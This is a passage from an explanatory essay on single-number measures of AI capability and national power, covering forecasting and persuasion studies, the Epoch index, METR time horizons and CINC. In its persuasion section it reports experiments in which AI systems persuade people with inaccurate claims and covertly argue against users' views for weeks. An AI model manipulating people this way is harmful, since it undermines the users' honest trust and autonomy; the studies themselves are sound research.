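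These contests measure how well forecasters predict events they do not influence. A strategist needs to know what would happen if a government imposed a tariff or a firm cut its prices. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. They are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

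### Picking successful ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a judgement closer to business strategy, using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the results in training. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

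Each language model compared every pair of the 30 projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more money. The researchers used each model's 870 comparisons to rank the projects. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers, about three each, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera without digital help.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
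|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | more than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers together | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The last column divides the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites by the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers did badly on the full ranking but well on this measure, because most of their mistakes were about mediocre projects. When a few ventures earn most of the returns, a forecaster can rank projects poorly overall and still invest well.

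The gap between the best model and the best investor is uncertain. With only 30 projects, the test gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Picking the best of about 20 models also leaves more room for a lucky score than picking the best of three investors. The managers' ranking was noisy too, since most comparisons rested on a single person's answer. But several models scored above 0.6, and models from the same families did well again on a second set of 26 projects.

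The study leaves out most of what a chief executive does. Nobody had to run a venture or respond to a competitor, and the results arrived within weeks. Barak and Edelman would count this as a short-term task, so they could accept the study's finding and still doubt that AI would make a much better chief executive.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, and compare it to trying to talk a dog out of a bone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests this with nearly 19,000 online conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people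 who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human estimate in the first two studies was higher than the AI average. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the comparison group gave, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for that charity persuaded people to give 7 pence more.

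The AI systems won largely by writing more. They sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, they only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The capacity to produce text looks more like a resource than like better strategy.

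Both effects also mostly faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4.

Both sides in these experiments had listeners who were paid to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

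The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the hidden campaign and 21 with the open conversation. Four in ten users in the hidden group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The rarity of the arguments only partly explains the small effect. Among users who received an argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion.

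Velez and colleagues note that few Americans have firm views on a basic income, so a hidden campaign on abortion or in a major election would probably achieve less. But they also told the assistant to be discreet and didn't train it specially to persuade, so a company could push harder. Users noticed even this mild version, however, and they rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

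Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world. Neither experiment covers an AI system that needs to convince one official or executive who already relies on its advice. Such a system would have that person's attention from the start, unlike the hidden campaign.

### How much leaders change results

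A leader's effect on a firm is hard to measure because struggling firms often replace their chief executives. In 2020 the economists Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided this problem by studying Danish firms whose chief executives went into hospital. Profitability fell while the chief executive was away, but not similarly when other senior managers were absent. So chief executives matter, although losing one for several weeks is very different from replacing an average one with a brilliant one.

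In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth under 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents with growth under their successors. They chose these deaths because their timing has little to do with the economy. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

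An extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth makes an economy about 35% larger after 20 years, so differences between leaders can compound even in a chaotic world. But growth measures a leader's strategic skill only if the leader is trying to achieve it. An autocrat who ruins the economy to stay in power for 30 years may be a very good strategist.

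## Single-number measures of AI capability

AI systems have no long record of winning and losing against rivals in business or politics, so researchers mostly rate them on tests. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems scored by the share a model solves. Several organisations combine benchmark scores into one number per model, using mathematics very similar to that used for chess ratings.

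### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because it can't distinguish between models that all do very well or very badly on it. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining many benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks.

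The method comes from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

This formula is the same as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that the slope varies between benchmarks. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

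Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, $a(C - D)$ for Claude is 0.1 × (130 − 145), or −1.5, which gives a score of 18%. For GPT-5 it is 0.5, which gives 62%.

The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Benchmark | Slope | Score at capability 140 | Score at capability 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
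|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

Epoch's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict all the scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, and publishes a range of plausible values around each capability estimate.

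Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them, just as two chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents.

As with chess ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

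Ho and colleagues instead set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to zero and its slope to one. On their scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. GPT-5's number is 46% larger than Claude's on that scale and 15% larger on Epoch's, but neither percentage is meaningful because each scale's zero point is arbitrary.

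On Epoch AI's capability index, differences between scores mean more than ratios. Epoch AI states that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, whatever its starting score. But the factor differs between benchmarks, and is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. In chess, a 200-point lead always means an expected score of 76%.

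Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the index's even spacing is a modelling assumption. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If Lewis is right, the index can show which of two models is more capable, but claims about how much more capable it is need other evidence.

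### How much one dimension explains

Every slope in the formula is positive, so a model with higher capability should do better on every benchmark. Real scores come fairly close to this. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In Ho and colleagues' data, the single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

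Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure using a different method, principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

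These figures probably overstate how well one number would separate rivals. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes the correlations up. States and firms compete using models from about the same date, and the correlations among those are likely to be weaker. Epoch also filled gaps in its table with the scores of similar models, which may have biased the component analysis by making the data more orderly.

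The second sum was barely larger than random data would produce, but its weights made sense. They were positive for benchmarks that take a model many steps, such as operating a computer, doing office tasks or running a factory in the game Factorio, and negative for understanding video and for the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the sum is called "Claudiness".

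Long, multi-step tasks resemble strategic action more than science questions do. A model could therefore have the highest overall index score but do worse than other models on these tasks, which matter more for getting things done. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Skill in one field, such as hacking, might be enough to gain power.

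Epoch describes two possible reasons one dimension dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the second dimension as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

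The difference matters for strategy because few benchmarks test strategic skill. In the deep world, a model that gains 20 points on the index should also become a better negotiator and planner. In the contingent world, it would improve at those things only if its developer trained it for them. Barak and Edelman argued that long-term strategy is especially hard to train.

### Putting models and people on one scale

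Forecasting that AI will outmatch governments or companies requires placing models and people on the same scale, and they don't fit well on one. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many models show the opposite pattern. In the formula for the index, the gap in log-odds between two test-takers is $a(C_1 - C_2)$, which has the same sign on every benchmark, so no choice of capabilities can put the person ahead on one test and the model ahead on another.

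In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four skills and added people at several levels, from the average adult to committees of specialists. Each benchmark has a weight for every skill. The formula adds up a test-taker's weighted skills and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depended on them most, and by their estimate the best models then compared with people as follows:

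| Skill | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human level, including committees of specialists |
| Carrying out long tasks | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | probably above the average person, below specialists |
| Older question-and-answer tests | no usable comparison, because nobody had run these tests on recent models |

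The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single-skill version did. But the results filled only 6% of the table, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of skills. The researchers therefore assumed that specialists are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a family of models usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently.

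Adding up skills also lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation didn't converge. Strategy may be more like this version, since a brilliant planner whom nobody trusts will struggle to build a coalition.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that different tasks are hard for people and for models. The researchers wrote several hundred short questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to human volunteers and 18 models. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest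 types for people and the hardest for models. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the accuracy figures don't describe ordinary questions, but they applied the same filter to every type.

The main factor in benchmark scores describes how AI models differ from one another. Most models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so larger, better-trained models tend to be better at many things at once. People acquire their abilities in other ways, so abilities that rise together in models need not do so in people. A government agency might be far behind a model in scientific knowledge but far ahead in noticing that a photograph doesn't match a story, and an index built from models could not place it meaningfully.

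### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids an arbitrary unit by measuring difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers:

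1. pay software engineers and other professionals to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed;
2. run the model on each task several times, typically six;
3. fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time;
4. read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If $h$ is the model's horizon and $t$ the human time for a task, the curve has the form

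$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

This is the same formula that the Epoch index uses, with $\log_2 h$ as the capability and $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty. If the slope $\beta$ is 0.6, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again wouldn't help it with the tasks it always failed.

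Hours are real units, but equal multiples of them aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

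The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of those tasks and relied on other estimates, mainly from experts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

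AI models' time horizons are growing faster than before. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's original tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its researchers added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

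Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like these tasks, most strategic decisions have no answer that a program can check.

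### Leaderboards based on votes

Chatbot Arena has users vote between pairs of models and calculates ratings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The rating gaps between top models are often too small to distinguish from chance. A model with a three-point lead over another is expected to win 50.4% of the votes between them. For a model with 5,000 votes against similar opponents, chance alone produces a margin of error of about ten points either way.

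Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of more than 57,000 votes put a different model first on Chatbot Arena. They had searched for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. On another set of comparisons, with expert judges and more carefully written questions, they had to remove about 3% of the votes to change the top model. This sensitivity matters little to anyone who treats the leading models as tied, but it is a problem for forecasts that depend on which developer is in first place.

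Unlike the Epoch index, vote-based ratings have a unit with a definite meaning, the chance of winning. Lewis points out that this meaning doesn't carry over to anything else. Someone whose chance of getting the higher mark on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has made two equal steps on an Elo scale, but hasn't necessarily gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability. The two models compared on Chatbot Arena also never respond to each other, since each writes its answer without seeing the other's and a third party decides between them.

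### The same model under different conditions

To act, a model needs software around it that determines what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. Changing this setup can affect the score as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

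The choice of setup also affects which model ranks higher. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, above Astra's 70.3% on the same setup but below Astra's 100% on an adapted one. A setup adapted for Claude might raise Fable's score too. The index formula cannot convert Astra's 30-point improvement into capability, because the formula's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

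The standard setup makes the comparison fairer. But a firm or government that wanted to win would use the best setup it could build, so the adapted score may better indicate what it could achieve. Similarly, in Leela's odds games, engineers made the program far stronger at playing without a queen by changing how it searched for moves.

Average scores also don't show how often a model fails at something it can usually do. The final version of *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The last column of the table shows what that figure would be if each model's errors were spread evenly and at random.

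| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries | All 16 if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Opus trails Astra by less than 7 percentage points on a single try and by more than 29 when a model has to be right every time. Some of Opus's failures were refusals to answer, which lowered its score on the stricter measure by about 4 points. All four models score higher on that measure than they would if their errors were random, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Those questions aren't always harder for people. In one group of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few mistakes.

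An examiner who picks questions at random will rarely hit such a weak spot, but an opponent who had found it would use it every time, as the amateur who learned the ring trick did against the Go program KataGo. The stricter measure is therefore more informative than the average for a contest, although even 16 tries are not a search for weaknesses.

Scores also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 points on questions about pictures. Computing power can therefore make up for a lack of skill in one field and do almost nothing in another. Odds chess revealed the same problem with exchange rates between skill and resources.

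### Do the scores predict success in open-ended work?

Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability, as measured by the Epoch index, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. But METR's tasks, like benchmark questions but unlike most real work, are self-contained and automatically scored. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

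In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

AI developers have begun to publish internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's agents perform. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of judging success all differ.

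The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with time horizons inferred from the Epoch index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

The shape of the curve explains part of this. Real tasks of the same length probably vary more in difficulty than METR's do, which makes the slope shallower. A model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon when the slope is 0.6, but only a twenty-fifth when the slope is 0.3. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the observed horizons without showing a weakness in the models. Naam's horizons are extrapolated from the index, so they could be too long even if METR's direct measurements are right.

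A better score can still make a difference at work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Claude Opus 4.6 in eight. That is a real advantage on a task with many possible approaches, though the task's goal was a single number that anyone could measure.

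The scores are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how much a given model can do unaided. A stronger test would have people judge the work of many models of about the same age on varied open-ended projects, then check whether the index predicts the results better than release dates alone. Hong's six models and METR's two are too few for such a test.

### Tasks and opponents

Even a perfect index of this kind would not be a rating of strategic power, because its formula uses a benchmark's difficulty where Elo uses an opponent's rating. A benchmark's difficulty stays the same when a model improves. Suppose two rival firms both move from a model at 150 to one at 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, both scores rise from 62% to 82%, but neither firm becomes more likely to beat the other.

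If only one firm gets the better model, its chance of winning should rise, but the index doesn't measure by how much. That depends on how fast the chance of winning grows with the gap in capability, which is the contest's slope. Benchmarks also have slopes, and those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI differ by a factor of more than two. The slope for a price war or a negotiation could be much shallower, especially where luck matters a lot. Estimating it requires results from actual contests. Simulated businesses and tournaments between AI systems provide some, because in them a model faces another player instead of a benchmark.

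Opponents also choose what to contest. A rival who can't match a model at writing software may go to court, lobby a regulator or hire away the people who run the model. A benchmark with a fixed list of questions doesn't test how a model copes when an opponent switches to something the model does badly. The index may also be too high for models whose developers trained them with particular benchmarks in mind, a practice Epoch suspects is more common among models that anyone can download.

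The index also omits resources, and users of the same AI model may have very different budgets. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. The index value is the same for a student who uses the same model for $20 a month. It doesn't measure how many copies of the model its owner can run, what accounts and machines those copies control, or how many people will act on their advice.

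## Single-number measures of national power

Unlike AI capability indexes, most measures of national power count resources, such as people, steel, money or weapons. They leave out how well a government uses those resources.

Political scientists want a single number for national power because many theories of war depend on comparing states' power. Balance-of-power theory predicts peace when rivals are evenly matched, since neither can impose its will on the other. Power-transition theory predicts war when a rising state catches up with the leading one. To test either theory, researchers must first determine which states are equally powerful.

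### Four formulas

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on conflict. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years from 1816 to 2022 and uses six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state's score is its average share of the world total:

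$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is how much state $i$ has of measure $k$, and the sum over $j$ runs over all states. A state with 20% of the world's soldiers and 10% of each of the other five measures scores 0.117. Researchers usually compare two states by their capability ratio, which is A's score divided by the sum of A's and B's. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for A's chance of winning, but nobody chose the six measures or their equal weights by fitting them to the results of wars.

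A single data error can greatly change a country's score. A typing error once put Russia's military personnel for 2000 at 15.2 million instead of about 1 million, and correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that totals like these flatter large, poor countries. A billion poor people produce a lot, but they consume most of it, and their government has to feed, police and defend them. Power depends on what is left over. Beckley's simple stand-in for that is GDP multiplied by GDP per person:

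$$\text{GDP} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

The second form shows how heavily the measure penalises population. If two countries have the same GDP and one has twice as many people, the more populous one scores half as high. A country's score can also fall when it gains territory. If a state with a GDP of 100 and a population of 10 annexes a poor region with a GDP of 10 and a population of 10, its score falls from 1,000 to 605. A small annexation raises the score only if output per person in the annexed region is more than half the national average.

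Other measures subtract the costs directly. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes one that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, which is GDP minus the least a country must spend to keep its population alive. On that measure, the annexation adds to a country's power as long as the region produces more than its own people need to survive.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, kept CINC's data and replaced its formula. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score, or DOE, is the chance that one state would defeat another in a military dispute. Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* describes the steps. They filled the gaps in the data with several sets of plausible values, trained a collection of machine learning models on each set, and combined the models' predictions. In outline, the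 score is a weighted average:

$$\text{DOE}_{AB} = \sum_m w_m\, f_m(x_A, x_B)$$

Each $f_m$ is a trained model that predicts A's chance of winning from A's and B's figures, and the weights $w_m$ add up to 1.

Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, objects that the usual measures focus on latent power, meaning the people and industry that could support an army, and count major weapons only indirectly. Souva's measure covers 1865 to 2019 and starts from each country's major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Like the other composites, it needs a rule for how much a warship counts relative to a tank.

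### The United States and the Soviet Union in 1980

CINC and Beckley's measure give sharply different results for the Cold War. The table uses rounded figures for 1980, including some Western estimates of Soviet data. It divides by the two rivals' combined total instead of the world's to keep the arithmetic short.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
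| Population | 228 million | 266 million | 54% |
| People in large cities | 57 million | 95 million | 63% |
| Steel production | 101 million tonnes | 148 million tonnes | 59% |
| Energy use (tonnes of oil equivalent) | 1,810 million | 1,150 million | 39% |
| Military personnel | 2.1 million | 3.9 million | 65% |
| Military spending | $144 billion | $201 billion | 58% |

The Soviet Union's average share is 56%, which puts it ahead, as it was on the official index that year. The spending row is the most doubtful, because American analysts estimated what Soviet forces would have cost at American prices, with conscripts on American pay. Leaving that row out barely changes the average.

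Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person. The economist Angus Maddison estimated American GDP at $4.23 trillion, or $18,600 per person, and Soviet GDP at $1.71 trillion, or $6,400 per person, in 1990 dollars. The United States therefore led by about 2.5 to one in GDP and 2.9 to one in GDP per person, or about seven to one on Beckley's measure.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other, so no war showed which measure was right. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, partly because it could not afford the rivalry, which supports Beckley's measure. But Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, and although the United States responded in 1980 with a grain embargo and a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, the troops stayed until 1989. A seven-to-one American lead is a poor guide to who controls a country on the Soviet border.

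*The Balance of Power and War* states that the available measures are all strongly correlated and that the choice between them rarely makes a massive difference to research. This can be true even though the measures disagree about the superpowers, because a correlation across all states mostly reflects very unequal pairs. Almost any measure puts the United States above Fiji, for example. Rivals are usually closer in power, so the choice of formula matters more when comparing them. Correlations between AI benchmarks have the same weakness.

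### Picking the winners of past wars

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle compared several standard measures of national power with the outcomes of twentieth-century wars and found that the measures predicted the winner about as well as a coin flip.

Beckley found that GDP times GDP per person identified winners better than GDP alone or CINC. In *The Power of Nations Code*, the blogger thirdwave reran this comparison on Beckley's data without limiting it to wars between two states. The side with the higher score won 107 of 141 contests (76%), not counting those that neither side won.

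| | Initiator won | Target won |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator ahead on Beckley's measure | 82 | 17 |
| Target ahead on Beckley's measure | 17 | 25 |

But the states that started these wars won 99 of the 141, so always picking the initiator would have been right 70% of the time. Picking the state ahead on the measure gets only eight more wars right. The measure is still informative, because initiators won 83% of the wars in which they were ahead on it and 40% of those in which they were behind.

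thirdwave also calculated how much of the variation in results each measure explained. The answer was 7% for CINC, 12% for GDP and 26% for Beckley's product. The three figures may cover slightly different wars, because the calculation drops any war for which that measure has a missing value. The data also split some large wars into several contests, whose results are probably related, so 141 overstates the amount of independent evidence.

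Carroll and Kenkel studied militarised disputes, a much broader category in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They report that the capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how these disputes end, and that their own score is an order of magnitude better. That may still be a modest improvement. If the capability ratio reduced the error from guessing by 1%, a score ten times as good would reduce it by 10%.

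These findings conflict less than they seem to. Biddle's coin-flip results and the 7% figure for CINC are both poor, and both concern gross totals. Beckley's product does better, but it was tested on wars that one side won. Most militarised disputes end in stalemate, and the ratio of two states' capabilities does not indicate whether either side will win. A measure could therefore be fairly good at picking the winner of a decisive war but bad at predicting the outcomes of disputes.

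Beckley's product of GDP and GDP per person may work for a different reason from the one he gives. Richer countries tend to have better-educated soldiers, better maintenance and more competent officials. If GDP represents a state's resources and GDP per person partly represents its skill, their product is the simplest contest formula, in which skill multiplies resources. The jump from 12% to 26% would then come from adding skill. Beckley argues instead that poor populations use up resources, which would produce the same jump, so the wars alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

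The DOE score poses a larger problem for a single scale because it makes a separate prediction for each pair of states, whereas CINC gives each state one number. The DOE method doesn't require these predictions to be consistent with one rating per state, as Elo's would be. DOE's improvement over CINC may come from better weights for components such as steel production and military personnel, so it doesn't prove that power is intransitive. One test would be to fit one number per state with the same data and methods and see how much of the improvement remains.

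### Biddle on how armies fight

Biddle argues that the standard measures have a poor record because they omit how armies use their forces. By the First World War, artillery and machine guns could destroy any large body of troops that crossed open ground. The armies that coped best developed what Biddle calls the modern system. In this system, attackers spread out, use cover, move in small groups and advance while other units fire on the enemy. Defenders do the same, but also arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves to stop a breakthrough.

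In two of Biddle's cases, the outcome differed from what material strength would suggest. In March 1918, the Germans attacked the British in France with a modest advantage in numbers and broke through because the British had placed too many troops near the front line. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through a deep, well-hidden defence.

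On this account, the value of extra forces depends on how both sides fight. More tanks and aircraft bring a crushing victory over an army that leaves itself exposed, but only limited gains against one that doesn't. A formula that adds a fixed amount of power for each tank can't reproduce that, just as no fixed number of rating points can represent the effect of a missing knight in chess.

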